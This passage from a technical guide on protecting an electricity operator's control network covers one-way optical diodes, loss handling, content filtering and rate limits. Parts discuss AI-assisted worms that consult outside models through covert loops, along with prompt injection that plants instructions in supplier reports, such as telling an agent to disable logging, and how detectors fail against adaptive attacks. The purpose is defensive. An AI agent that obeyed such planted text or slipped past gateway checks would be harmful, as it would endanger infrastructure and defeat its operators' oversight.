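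Separate paths still form a loop, since instructions can arrive by one and answers can leave by the other, but the loop may be very slow. Suppose a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built were inside the control network, depended on a model outside it, and could hide one answer in each daily schedule. It might need 300 queries for a single target, which would take 300 days at one query a day. The worm could shorten this by combining questions or using the much larger update flow, so 300 days is an illustration, not a minimum.

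The loop would become much faster if software automatically replied to everything that came in. The NCSC advises against a common design that does this, in which one diode points each way and software on the trusted side reads untrusted data and manages the exchange. The diodes enforce direction, but an attacker who exploited a flaw in that software could gain a foothold inside with a working return path. For a design to count as cross-domain, the NCSC expects hardware to at least check the structure of untrusted data before such software reads it.

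The agency's advice is also moving towards designing the whole exchange at once. The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) describes cross-domain work as a way to understand and reduce the risks in data flows, rather than as a single appliance between two networks. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the agency is phasing out its older import and export designs in favour of new cross-domain ones. For the electricity operator, this means checking what the incoming and outgoing paths could do together before approving either. For example, an automatic receipt for each software update might look harmless on the export list but would let an attacker see which files had got through.

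## Building a one-way link

The electricity operator needs at least two one-way links, one to carry measurements out and one to bring in schedules and updates. Each link's hardware is an optical fibre with no return path for light. Most of the work goes into the software, because ordinary network programs rely on replies.

### The hardware

Optical fibre network equipment usually uses two fibres, one for each direction. Each device has a transmit port with a light source and a receive port with a light sensor. To make a diode, the builder connects the sender's transmit port to the receiver's receive port and leaves out the return fibre. Stevens (1999), in *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, a report from Australia's defence research organisation, calls this missing fibre the essential part of a diode. Stevens rules out equipment that uses one fibre and one component for both directions.

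Without the return fibre, the sending device normally won't work, because it needs light at its own receive port. Stevens added a third device solely to shine a steady signal into that port. Story and den Besten instead used a splitter, which sends half of the sender's light to the receiver and half back to the sender. The returning light comes from the sender itself, so it carries nothing from the other network.

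Their diode consisted of the splitter and two media converters, which turn electrical network signals into light and back. Electrical tape covered the receiving converter's unused transmit port. The parts cost about $70 in spring 2025.

Cylab's *Data Diode*, a set of project notes, warns that some converters don't suit this design because a feature called Far End Fault makes them stop transmitting when they stop receiving. Some models have a switch that turns the feature off. *A DIY, low-cost data diode for ICS*, from the hobbyist project DYODE, includes an even cheaper version with limited performance, which uses an optocoupler, a component that passes a signal internally as light.

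Commercial diodes work on the same principle. BAE Systems describes its product as a one-way repeater that receives light at one port and retransmits it from another. It comes in versions from 100 megabits to 10 gigabits per second, and a server on each side runs the transfer software.

Stevens argues that the one-way guarantee depends on two conditions that an inspector can check: no fibre runs in the reverse direction, and the receiver's sensor has not been replaced with a part that can also transmit. If both hold, data cannot flow backwards through the link even if malware controls the computers at both ends.

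### How a message gets across

Before a computer sends data to a neighbour on an Ethernet network, it requests the neighbour's hardware address. A diode blocks the reply, so an administrator has to enter the receiver's address by hand. Some programs avoid this step by broadcasting to every device on the link, and the receiver is the only one.

TCP is a bigger obstacle, because it exchanges messages in both directions before it sends any data. Chan and Zhou (2022), in *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid*, describe the usual solution for the control systems of power grids. A proxy, a program that stands in for another machine, imitates the destination on the sending side. A second proxy imitates the source on the receiving side. Together they make a protocol break, and a measurement from the operator's control network would cross it like this:

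1. A program on the control network opens a TCP connection to the sending computer, which replies as the office database would.
2. The sending computer extracts the measurement, numbers it, adds any data needed to repair losses, and puts the result into UDP packets.
3. One media converter turns the packets into light, and the other turns the light back into electrical signals.
4. The receiving computer reassembles the measurement and checks it for errors.
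5. The receiving computer opens a new TCP connection to the office database and delivers the measurement.

The program on the control network gets a normal acknowledgement in step 1, but this confirms only that the sending computer has the measurement. The program still gets acknowledgements when the receiving computer is off.

Stevens built a similar system for email and files. The sender transmitted a small packet before each item, giving its type, length, origin, destination and serial number, and another after it to mark the end. Only one program could use the link at a time, so the receiver never had to separate mixed streams.

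A database is harder to copy over a one-way link, because commercial databases usually coordinate their copies through two-way connections. Stevens suggests transferring the whole database once and then sending only the changes. This would suit the operator's historian.

### What to do about lost packets

A one-way link cannot carry requests to resend data, so the sender has to prevent packet loss or send enough extra data for the receiver to reconstruct missing packets.

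Pacing means pausing between packets so that the receiver can keep up. It slows the transfer but adds no extra data. A larger receive buffer, the memory that holds packets until a program reads them, also helps because it lets the receiver fall behind briefly. Stevens cites experiments in which researchers enlarged the buffers, gave the receiving program priority, and then used 98% of a 10-megabit link's capacity without losing data.

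Repetition is simple but doubles the traffic. Nilsen's 1997 patent, *Method for transferring data from an unsecured computer to a secured computer*, covers a system that sends everything twice and gives a warning on the receiving side if both copies contain errors. Losses tend to come in bursts, so the copies need to be spaced apart. Story and den Besten's program, pydiode, sends a group of 100 packets and then repeats the group, so a single burst must be more than 100 packets long to destroy both copies of any packet.

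Forward error correction can repair losses with less extra data. In the simplest form, the sender combines packets A and B into a third packet, and the receiver can rebuild any one of the three from the other two. More advanced codes add a chosen number of repair packets to a large block of data and can replace roughly that many lost packets anywhere in the block. If more are lost, the block can't be recovered.

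If the items have serial numbers, the receiver can list any that are missing and, as a last resort, someone can ask for them by phone. Stevens advises against sending this list back electronically on links that protect secrets, because it could become a covert channel.

The operator's three one-way flows need different ways of handling lost data. A lost measurement matters little if a new one follows within seconds. A schedule is only about 4 kilobytes, so the office can easily send it ten times over several minutes. A software update is useless if any part is missing, so it needs error correction, a check of the whole file and a phone number to call if the transfer fails.

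### How reliable a cheap diode can be

Story and den Besten tested their $70 diode between two small Linux PCs, and also between two Mac minis. In each transfer, they sent 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) of random data and checked whether an identical copy arrived. They made 10,000 transfers at every setting.

To find out why packets went missing, they wrote a program whose core is 44 lines long and recorded which packets it lost. On Linux, 99.99% of the losses happened because the receiving program was too slow to read packets that had already reached the computer. Linux gives a program a 213-kilobyte receive buffer by default, which fills in less than two milliseconds at 1 gigabit per second, so a program that stops reading for longer than that to write its output will lose packets.

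About one packet in 50 million was still lost. These losses came in clusters, the largest of which was 109 packets.

Story and den Besten then compared their own pydiode with three existing open-source programs. Netcat is a general networking tool with no protection against loss. UDPcast and lidi both use error correction, and lidi comes from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency. These are the Linux results:

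| Program | Setting | Successful transfers | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| netcat | No options available | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| UDPcast | No error correction, no speed limit | 78.79% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast | 32 repair packets per 128 data packets, 750 Mbit/s | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi | 2% repair data (the default) | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi | 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode | Everything sent once, no speed limit | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
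| pydiode | Everything sent twice, no speed limit | 100% | 2.35 s |

Lidi divides data into blocks of about 500 packets, so its default of 2% repair data adds only about 10 repair packets per block. This is too few, because transfers that lost packets and failed at this setting had typically lost 57. With 50% repair data, each block gets about 250 repair packets. At that setting, 93 of the 10,000 transfers lost packets, and lidi repaired them all.

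The operator's weekly updates come to 40 gigabits, or 40 transfers of this size. If failures are independent, lidi's default, with its success rate of 99.29%, would spoil at least one transfer in about a quarter of all weeks. With netcat, all 40 would arrive intact in only about one week in twelve. Even 10,000 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, at which the operator would expect less than one failed transfer a year.

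Slower sending did not always help. The 44-line program could either read packets and write its output in a single thread, which does one thing at a time, or hand the writing to a second thread. With the largest packets, the success rates were:

| Speed limit | One thread | Separate thread for writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 Mbit/s | 32.62% | 100% |
| 750 Mbit/s | 75.29% | 100% |
| 1 Gbit/s | 99.11% | 99.92% |
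| None | 99.61% | 99.81% |

Pacing worked as expected with two threads, but with one thread it made the results far worse. Story and den Besten do not explain why. They note that their result contradicts earlier advice to slow down, and they recommend keeping the sending rate steady. Pydiode keeps its rate steady by filling quiet periods with repeated data and padding.

The operator's measurements flow at 200 kilobits per second, 2,500 times slower than the slowest speed in the table. The default buffer would take more than eight seconds to fill at that rate, so overflows seem unlikely. But the one-thread results are a good reason to test the link at the speed it will use.

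Packet size and buffer size also affect how many transfers succeed. With small packets, the default buffer and no speed limit, only 9.85% of the test program's transfers succeeded on Linux. Using the largest packets raised this to 99.95%. Using small packets with a larger buffer of 8.4 megabytes raised it to 99.99%.

The larger buffer requires administrator rights on Linux. Story and den Besten left it out of their comparison of the four programs because they wanted results that would also apply to devices such as phones. A gateway's owner has those rights and should use the larger buffer. In *Tweaking parameters*, part of the instructions for lidi, ANSSI recommends enlarging the receiving network card's own queue as well.

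The tests did not cover Windows. They also exposed faults outside the transfer programs. Three Mac minis crashed repeatedly under heavy use, in some runs after 35 to 71 hours. Story and den Besten expect these crashes to be an obstacle to using such machines in industry.

### What a commercial diode adds

The $70 doesn't include the two computers or the labour of setting up and maintaining the link, but it is still far below the six-figure price of some commercial diodes.

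Part of the higher price may cover ready-made proxies for industrial protocols, support and certification. Chan and Zhou report that diodes have reached EAL7, the highest assurance grade in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security. But this grade doesn't measure how many files a diode loses. Story and den Besten found that vendors publish no data on their products' reliability, so it is unclear whether expensive diodes lose less data than cheap ones. A buyer could repeat the 10,000-transfer test on a commercial product. The transfers would take about four and a half hours at lidi's speed.

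The amount of code also matters, especially for an inward link. The receiving program then sits on the protected side and reads whatever an attacker sends, so a flaw in it could let the attacker in. Pydiode has 1,887 lines of code and needs only Python's standard library. Lidi has 3,592 lines of its own but relies on other packages with a further 887,355, which is a lot to audit for an inward link. Code size matters less for the outgoing measurements, because the receiving program runs in the office.

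### What each direction blocks

The direction of a diode determines how it restricts an attacker. In this table, "blocked" refers only to the link with the diode, since malware may have other routes.

| What an attacker may want to do | Diode pointing outward | Diode pointing inward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Get hostile code into the protected network | Blocked | Possible, inside permitted data |
| Send commands or updates to malware already inside | Blocked | Possible, inside permitted data |
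| Receive stolen data | Possible | Blocked |
| Get a reply from malware inside | Possible | Blocked |
| Let malware inside consult an AI model outside | Blocked, because no answers can enter | Blocked, because no queries can leave |
| Damage data or machinery inside | Possible only if malware got in another way | Possible if hostile code gets in and runs |

Malware that an engineer brings in on a USB drive can send stolen data out through an outward diode by hiding it among the measurements, and it could also falsify the measurements. Chan and Zhou describe how the Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility, could hide its activity from the control station. If similar malware infected the operator's generators, the office might keep receiving normal readings while the machines failed.

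With an inward diode, an attacker can't tell which attempts succeeded, but a program that arrives complete can still do damage. An attacker can also flood the receiving computer with junk. Stevens suggests a packet filter that accepts only the ports, or numbered channels, that the diode software uses, but an attacker who controls the sending computer could flood those too.

Repetition and error correction, which compensate for lost packets, deliver a hostile file as reliably as a harmless one. A diode can also be fast. At the speed lidi reached with 50% repair data, the 119 gigabytes of model weights in the Palisade experiments would cross in about 26 minutes. An inward link therefore also needs a content filter and a rate limit.

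### Links that return only acknowledgements

Some designers have tried to keep most of a diode's security while confirming to the sender that its messages arrived. Ogurtsov and colleagues compare several ways to do this for a link into a secret network. The simplest uses a filter that lets only acknowledgements back, but their timing can carry a covert message. Adding a buffer for messages in transit still leaves a large covert channel.

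The best-known attempt to fix the timing is the Pump, which Kang and Moskowitz designed at the US Naval Research Laboratory. It works as follows:

1. A computer on the less secret network sends a message to the Pump.
2. The Pump stores the message in its buffer, waits for a partly random time and sends an acknowledgement.
3. The Pump separately forwards the message to the secret network, and deletes its copy when that side acknowledges it.

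The sender thus gets its acknowledgement from the Pump rather than from the secret network. But when the Pump's buffer is full, it cannot accept another message until the secret network takes one, so malware there could let the buffer fill and again signal through the timing of acknowledgements.

Kang and Moskowitz make it difficult for malware to signal through delays by tying the average delay to the secret side's recent response times. In normal use, the sender slows to about the secret side's speed, so the buffer rarely fills and little time is wasted. Malware that stalls to send a signal raises the average, which also slows its later signals.

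The delays also vary at random, with no fixed maximum. If there were one, malware could send a clear signal by waiting longer. Kang and Moskowitz calculate that the link leaks less than 1/*n* as much as a conventional one, where *n* is the number of messages the buffer holds.

The Pump also survives crashes. It can keep undelivered messages in memory that holds its contents without power, and it uses message numbers to recognise duplicates when a sender tries again. According to *The Pump*, a set of slides by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, the laboratory finished a hardware version in January 2004, with a separate processor for each network. About 60 were in use by the time of the slides, and the price for US defence customers was $3,000.

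The Pump's main drawback is that its security is hard to verify. An inspector can check a diode by looking at its cables, but checking a Pump means analysing its software and the statistics of its delays. Ogurtsov and colleagues call the Pump "very hard to analyze", and Stevens expected its formal evaluation to be much harder than a diode's. Nearly two decades after the first design, Kadloor, Kiyavash and colleagues (2012), including Kang and Moskowitz, were still modelling how much information its acknowledgements could leak.

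The operator would gain little from a Pump, because the measurements repeat every few seconds and the operator doesn't need to know whether each one arrived. A Pump on the outward link would also send acknowledgements into the control network. If the Pump generated them itself, they could not carry entry code, but someone in the office could vary their timing to send a short command to malware inside.

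On the inward link, an acknowledgement would confirm that an update had reached the Pump, but not whether it had passed a filter further in. This limits what an attacker could learn, but it also makes the acknowledgement less useful to the staff, who would learn more from a weekly phone call. Chan and Zhou doubt that a diode with any added reverse channel keeps its advantage over a firewall, and they describe human communication as the way to send feedback into a system behind a pure diode.

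### Silent failures and accidental bypasses

A one-way link can fail without the sender detecting it. In one UDPcast trial, the receiver apparently missed the opening "hello" packet and was still waiting hours later. It exited only after Story and den Besten ran the sending program again. When a lidi transfer failed, the receiving program never exited, so they had to stop it after 60 seconds.

Lidi's *Session*, a documentation page for a modified version of the program, explains that if the receiver cannot rebuild one block of a session (one continuous transfer), it discards every later block until a new session begins. Five gigabytes of updates would fill about 6,800 blocks, so one bad block near the start of a single session could waste almost the whole transfer. The operator should send each file in its own session.

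If a technician replaces the receiving computer's network card and forgets to update the manually entered address, the sender will keep transmitting to the old card's address.

The receiving side has to detect all these failures. Stevens suggests that the sender transmit a regular list of everything it has sent, so that software on the other side can find the gaps. The operator could also send a short test message every minute and have an alarm sound in the office if several in a row fail to arrive. Office staff would then phone the control room.

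A cable that bypasses the diode is harder to notice, because transfers keep working normally. In their test setup, Story and den Besten joined the two computers directly with an ordinary Ethernet cable so that the sender could control the receiver, and connected both to the campus network for remote management. This was reasonable in a laboratory, and they watched the converters' lights to confirm that the test data went through the diode. In a power plant, the same wiring would give an attacker a two-way path around the diode.

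An administrator who wants to manage both ends from one desk could easily recreate this arrangement, so the operator needs a separate management network for each side. Someone also has to trace every cable from both computers when the link is installed and after any later work. Stevens adds that the diode itself needs physical protection against rewiring. Tape over a transmit port is weak protection because a technician could mistake the missing fibre for a fault and plug one in. Chan and Zhou describe a sturdier method, removing the transmitter from the receiving device and the sensor from the sending one.

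## Filtering what passes

A diode that points inward lets through hostile files as well as generating schedules, so the electricity operator needs a content filter on that link. Office networks mostly rely on scanners, which look for signs of malware. High-assurance gateways also use scanners, but they rely mainly on converting each item into a format so simple that a small program can check every byte.

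### The sequence of steps

The operator's filter works in this order:

| Step | What happens | What it removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. End the protocol | The gateway closes the sender's connection and keeps only the item | Attacks in packets, headers and connection behaviour |
| 2. Convert | A converter extracts the needed information and writes it in a simple format | Scripts, attachments and unused parts of the file |
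| 3. Check the structure | Separate equipment compares every byte with a strict definition | Malformed items, including any from a hijacked converter |
| 4. Check the meaning | The checker compares the values with rules | Well-formed items that make no sense or that the owner forbids |
| 5. Rebuild | A program on the protected side makes a new file in the format people use | Whatever was left of the original file's layout |
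| 6. Scan | Antivirus software examines the new file | Known malware, mainly in items that the gateway cannot convert |
| 7. Hold | A person reviews anything doubtful | Cases that no fixed rule covers |

The converter is the part most exposed to attack, because it opens files sent by attackers. Software that reads office documents is large and has many flaws, so the designer should assume that an attacker will eventually use a file to take over the converter. The attacker could then send anything from the converter, but only to the checker, which runs on separate equipment and accepts only the simple format. To get further, the attacker would need either a harmful item that is valid in that format or a flaw in the checker, and both are harder to find when the format is simpler.

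Some vendors build the checker in hardware. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* describes a design in which software converts the data and a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) verifies it. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers configure for a particular task. A checker made only of such circuits runs no program that a malformed item could hijack. It can still contain design mistakes, and its owner has to prevent anyone from changing its configuration over the network.

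The order of the steps matters because a transformation can undo an earlier check. Microsoft's *Data Transformations & Data Security* advises programmers to finish every transformation before they run a security check. Suppose a filter refuses any text that contains a certain command, and a later step deletes invisible characters. An attacker can put an invisible character in the middle of the command, so that the filter doesn't recognise it and the later step restores it. Rebuilding a file is also a transformation, so the operator scans the rebuilt file rather than the original.

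Scanning is weaker than converting and verifying because a scanner has to recognise each new piece of malware. An attacker can buy the same scanner and adjust the malware until it passes. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested generated a separate attack for each machine, so a scanner that recognised one attack might miss the next. A converter that drops all scripts doesn't have to tell hostile ones from harmless ones, but people lose the harmless ones too.

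A scanner is still worth having, partly because an alert shows the operator that someone is trying to get in. Australia's *Information Security Manual* requires that data staff import by hand be scanned for malicious and active content (ISM-0657), and that anything that fails a check stay in quarantine until someone has reviewed it (ISM-1778, 2022).

### The NCSC's move to pipelines

The NCSC's older pattern for importing data already centred on converting and verifying it. Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems* summarises the pattern as turning complex formats into simple ones, verifying their structure and meaning, and preventing active code from running at the destination. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a vendor brochure, gives much the same steps.

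The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* of May 2026 replaces that pattern and its counterpart for exports with a pipeline, which according to Digital Watch is a sequence of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones of different trust. The guidance covers video communications and requests to online services as well as document imports.

Six design principles replace an older set of 13, which ranged from protection against hostile content to patching and audit. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* lists the older set. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) reports that the NCSC no longer recommends those 13 principles for new end-to-end architectures. The NCSC has also promised template patterns for secure transfers. The older principles will remain part of the agency's assurance scheme for some time.

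The change of guidance doesn't weaken the case for converting and verifying, because that case depends on how file formats work. The main practical difference for the operator is that the steps don't all have to happen in one appliance. For example, staff could check an update's signature outside the gateway, as long as the gateway checks it again and no item can skip a step.

The NCSC wrote the guidance for organisations facing attackers who can develop or obtain zero-days and chain several together. Against such attackers, two steps that rely on the same code are little better than one, since a single flaw could defeat both. The converter and the checker should therefore not share a software library for reading files.

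### Why complex formats defeat checking

Checking a PDF and passing it through unchanged would be more convenient, but the filter might miss a script that the PDF software on the protected network finds. A PDF can contain text, fonts, several kinds of compressed image, forms, attached files and scripts, and the format's specification is about a thousand pages long. Many real files break the specification's rules, and programs try to repair them in different ways, so two programs can interpret the same file differently.

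Researchers in language-theoretic security (LangSec) explain such failures using formal language theory. They treat the set of all valid inputs to a program as a language, and argue that the program should check that the whole input belongs to that language before acting on any part of it.

How well filtering works depends on the language the items are written in. If every item is a table with a fixed number of digits in each column, a few lines of code can decide whether an item is valid, and another program can prove that the filter and the destination accept exactly the same items. For more complex languages, mathematicians have proved that no program can make that comparison in every case. Formats that include a general scripting language are even harder to filter, because no program can work out in every case what a script will do.

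A file format can be dangerous even if it doesn't support scripts. In 2021, attackers broke into iPhones with a PDF disguised as a GIF image. Google's Project Zero security team found that they had exploited a flaw in the decoder for an old image-compression format, then used more than 70,000 of that format's drawing commands to build a small virtual computer.

DARPA, the US military research agency, started the SafeDocs programme in 2018 to deal with this problem. It aimed to define simpler, safer subsets of existing formats and to give programmers tools for building readers that accept only those subsets. One result was the Arlington PDF Model, a description of PDF objects that software can use to check files. Describing PDF this precisely took a research programme, so a gateway's owner has good reason not to attempt it alone.

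Even security agencies often leave hidden data in the PDFs they publish. *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (2021) examined 39,664 of these files and found that only 8% had received the fullest level of cleaning.

### Content disarm and reconstruction

Vendors sell software that converts and rebuilds office files under the name content disarm and reconstruction (CDR). Everfox says its version extracts information that describes a PDF, discards the original, and builds a new PDF from that information.

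The same method works on polyglots, files that are valid in two formats, such as a picture that is also a program. *ImSan*, a tool from *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024), loads a picture and creates a new file containing only the data needed to display it. This removes anything an attacker added before or after the picture or in its comments.

CDR can also be less thorough. SecureIQLab's *2024 Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR) Validation Report* covers a product whose owner sets a policy for which elements to remove, such as macros (small programs inside documents) and embedded objects. Like a scanner, a policy that lists what to remove can miss an attack that uses an unlisted feature. Building a new file from a short list of permitted elements avoids this problem.

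Three laboratories have tested one CDR product, OPSWAT's Deep CDR, and none of them reported a hostile file that got through:

- In 2023, SE Labs' *Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR)* (2023) used targeted attacks hidden in common formats such as office documents, web pages and archives.
- In 2024, SecureIQLab tested 12 categories of file, including polyglots and archives nested several layers deep. It gave the product 100% for removing threats and 100% for keeping files usable.
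- In 2026, AV-Comparatives ran more than 300 cases across about 50 formats. OPSWAT (2026) reports that the product passed every case and kept the files usable.

These results are less conclusive than they look. SecureIQLab reports percentages but not the number of files tested, and it checked harmless files in only five of its categories. With 300 cases and no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, even if the cases were a random sample of attacks. Spread over 50 formats, 300 cases average six per format, and six passes with no failures are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 40% for that format.

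"Usable" also depends on the policy. SecureIQLab points out that a failure can only be judged against the owner's policy. If the policy removes macros, a spreadsheet that no longer calculates anything can count as a success, though the person who needed it would call it damaged.

A larger sample of viruses does not necessarily make a test more informative. Deep Secure's *Testing the Efficacy of Content Threat Removal* (2019), a vendor's test of its own product, drew on a database of more than 30 million known viruses. But viruses generally target ordinary computers, and the greater danger to a gateway is a file written to attack the converter.

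There is little independent academic work on content disarm and reconstruction (CDR). *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of RTF Files a Zero File Trust Methodology* (2023) found many publications that stressed CDR's importance but none that discussed its effectiveness and drawbacks in detail. The paper presents a system for RTF files only, because each format needs its own handling.

The tests are good evidence that CDR removes common attacks from common files. They are much weaker evidence that it stops an attacker who studies the product first, so the operator uses CDR as the converter and puts an independent checker after it.

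### Tables of readings

The operator's outgoing measurements are the easiest items to filter. Each row has a time, a generating unit's number, a code for the quantity measured and its value. The connection from the control network ends at the gateway, which writes each row with a fixed number of digits per column. The checker rejects any row with a letter, an extra column or a missing digit.

Even a plain table can carry an attack if the gateway doesn't restrict what each column may contain. Spreadsheet programs treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula, so malware in the control network could try to reach the office network by putting a formula where a reading belongs. A gateway that accepts only digits in that column would block the formula.

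Checking the meaning takes more thought, because a filter that refuses any voltage outside the normal range would block the readings the dispatcher most needs to see during a fault. The limits should therefore match what the sensor can physically report, and anything beyond them should raise an alarm rather than be dropped silently.

The incoming schedules go through the same kind of filter, with tighter limits. The checker stores the maximum output and maximum rate of change for each of the 20 units, so it can reject a schedule that exceeds them. It cannot determine whether a plausible schedule is the one the dispatcher meant to send, so an engineer still reads it.

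Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* reports that the agencies want owners to simplify the instructions they send into operational technology so that filters can inspect them. The schedule already has a fixed format that filters can inspect. If the dispatcher's office sent a spreadsheet or an email instead, the operator would have to convert it first.

### A PDF report

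Each week's software updates come with a PDF report from the supplier, which explains what the updates fix and in what order to install them. The operator's engineers want to read it in the control room.

The converter first checks that the file is a PDF. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed defence for AI systems, does this by comparing a file's opening bytes with the type its name indicates. This catches crude disguises but not every polyglot. The converter then extracts the text and pictures and discards the rest.

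The gateway forwards text in a limited set of characters and each picture as an uncompressed grid of pixels. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels at three bytes per pixel must be exactly 3,000,000 bytes long, so the checker can verify its structure by counting the bytes. Any combination of colours is a valid picture, so there is almost nothing for the decoder on the other side to misread. An attacker could still hide information in the colours, but some program inside would have to be able to extract it.

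On the protected side, another program builds a new PDF from the text and pictures. The new PDF lacks the original's links, forms and supplier's digital signature. If the engineers need to know who wrote the original, the gateway can check the signature before conversion and add a statement of the result.

Conversion sometimes introduces errors in text and layout, and a table with a shifted column could mislead an engineer. The operator could instead turn every page into a picture, which preserves the appearance exactly but makes the text unsearchable and takes more bandwidth. An A4 page at 150 dots per inch takes up about 6.5 megabytes uncompressed, so a 20-page report would be about 130 megabytes and take nearly two minutes to send over a 10-megabit-per-second link.

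### A signed software update

Conversion does not work for updates. An update is a program, so removing its executable code would leave nothing useful. The supplier also attaches a digital signature, a number calculated from the file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to confirm that the file came from the key's holder and has not changed since, so altering even one bit during conversion would make the signature invalid.

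The filter therefore relies on other steps:

1. The gateway ends the connection and copies the update, without any accompanying files, into a fresh container of a fixed layout.
2. The checker verifies the update's size and signature before any program unpacks it.
3. The checker confirms that the product is on the operator's list and that the version is newer than the installed one.
4. Antivirus software scans the update.
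5. An engineer installs it on a spare machine and, if all goes well, releases it.

The version check matters because an old update's signature stays valid. Without the check, an attacker could resend an old update to bring back a flaw that the supplier had since fixed. The operator's staff should also install the public key by hand, because an attacker who could send a new key through the gateway could then sign any file and have it pass the signature check.

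Signatures greatly reduce the danger of the 5-gigabyte weekly allowance, because the checker would block a small AI model or a worm's harness that lacked one. However, a signature proves only where an update came from, and an attacker who has compromised the supplier may be able to sign malware. The filter therefore gives much weaker protection for updates than for schedules.

### Plain text that an AI agent reads

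Suppose the operator now installs an AI agent in the control network to read the supplier's reports and prepare each week's updates. The filter has reduced the report to plain text and pictures, so no script or macro is left. But the text might include an instruction to skip a certain machine or turn off its logging. Because the instruction uses permitted characters and has a normal length, it passes every structural check, and the agent may obey it.

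This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Osborne Clarke reports that the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists it among the threats that AI has added or enhanced. It is a serious problem for gateways because the attacker needs no flaw in the software that reads the file. If the agent can run commands, a sentence or two of text can replace entry code.

A filter can remove text that people cannot see. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) describes a system that prepares journal manuscripts for AI models to read. It deletes white text on a white background, text of size zero and invisible characters, and produces a plain-text version. If a scanned document's text layer does not match the visible page, a person inspects it. These steps make it more likely that a human reviewer and the AI read the same words, but they do not remove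 instructions written in visible text.

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases. Attackers used to type commands into web forms, and careless programs passed them to the database as part of a query. The textbook *Secure input handling* covers one remedy, a "safe builder", which constructs the query so that the user's data cannot become part of the command. Language models have no equally firm boundary between instructions and data. The operator's instructions and the supplier's report both reach the model as tokens in one sequence, and the model can rely only on its training to tell which to obey.

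The other option is to detect hostile text, usually with a second AI model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, including filters that screen text before the main model reads it. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, because they had tested against fixed sets of attacks.

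Test data can also make a detector seem better than it is. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) contains 9,740 items for testing whether detectors can spot malicious "skills", which are packages of instructions that AI agents load. Some items came from automatic generators that left recognisable marks, such as a standard dividing line in 888 documents. A detector might learn to spot these marks instead of malice, so the researchers removed them and retrained their simple text detectors as a control.

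Models themselves have become better at ignoring planted instructions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that attackers in one demanding test succeeded about 5% of the time with one attempt, about 34% with ten, and 63% with 100. Newer models may do better, but an attacker who can send a report every week gets many attempts.

The operator gets more protection by changing what crosses the gateway and what the agent can do. The supplier could fill in a form with the product, the version number, the machines affected and whether they need a restart. The checker can verify each field, and none has room for a sentence. The full report can still go to the engineers, somewhere the agent cannot read it.

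If the agent must read free text, it should not be able to install anything or change settings. Osborne Clarke reports that the NCSC and its partner agencies recommend limiting agents' access in this way and starting them on low-risk tasks. The operator's agent would propose an installation order, and an engineer would compare it with the supplier's report before doing the work.

### False accepts and false refusals

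A filter makes a false accept when it passes a hostile item, and a false refusal when it blocks a legitimate one. Its pass probability is the share of hostile items that it passes.

Any step that judges how suspicious an item looks has to trade one error for the other. Suppose a detector gives every document a score, and the gateway holds those above a certain level for a person to review. Lowering the level catches more attacks but also holds more ordinary documents. These invented figures show the effect for an office that imports 200 legitimate documents a week:

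| Setting | Legitimate documents held per week | Pass probability | Chance that at least one of 20 hostile documents passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose | 1 (0.5%) | 20% | 99% |
| Medium | 10 (5%) | 5% | 64% |
| Strict | 40 (20%) | 1% | 18% |

If each review takes 15 minutes, the strict setting requires ten hours of work a week. It may also be less safe than expected from the figures. Reviewers who see 40 harmless documents for every hostile one may start approving them without reading closely, and staff who are tired of waiting may bring files in on a USB drive.

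The last column gives the chance that at least one item gets through, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the pass probability and *n* is the number of items the attacker sends. This formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often wrong. In Anthropic's test, a 5% chance per attempt would have given more than 99% after 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%. Some targets evidently withstood the attacks no matter how often the attackers tried.

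The formula can also be too optimistic, because an attacker who learns which items the gateway refused can improve the next one. The gateway should therefore send both refusal notices and receipts only to the operator's own staff.

A strict format largely avoids the trade-off. The checker for schedules can refuse every malformed item without refusing any that the dispatcher's software writes correctly, because the two sides agreed on the format in advance. Its false refusals come mostly from unannounced changes. If the operator adds a twenty-first generating unit and forgets to update the format's definition, the checker will refuse every schedule until someone updates it.

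## Setting a limit on the rate

Any content filter can let some malware through, so the electricity operator also limits how much can enter its control network in a given time. A gateway can cap bytes, messages or new connections, or hold everything for a fixed time before releasing it. These limits slow different kinds of malware.

### How long a transfer takes

The effect of a cap on bytes follows from a simple formula:

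time = size ÷ rate

Network speeds are usually in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, so multiply the size by eight first.

The operator's 5 gigabytes of weekly updates average 66 kilobits per second (kbit/s) over the week. The operator sets the inward cap at 100 kbit/s, which leaves about a third of the link free.

| What crosses | Size | Time at 100 kbit/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A daily schedule | 4 KB | 0.3 seconds |
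| An AI agent without its model | 1 MB | 80 seconds |
| A week's software updates | 5 GB | 4.6 days |
| A small AI model | 5 GB | 4.6 days |
| A medium AI model | 13 GB | 12 days |
| A large AI model | 100 GB | 93 days |
| A frontier model | 1 TB | 2.5 years |

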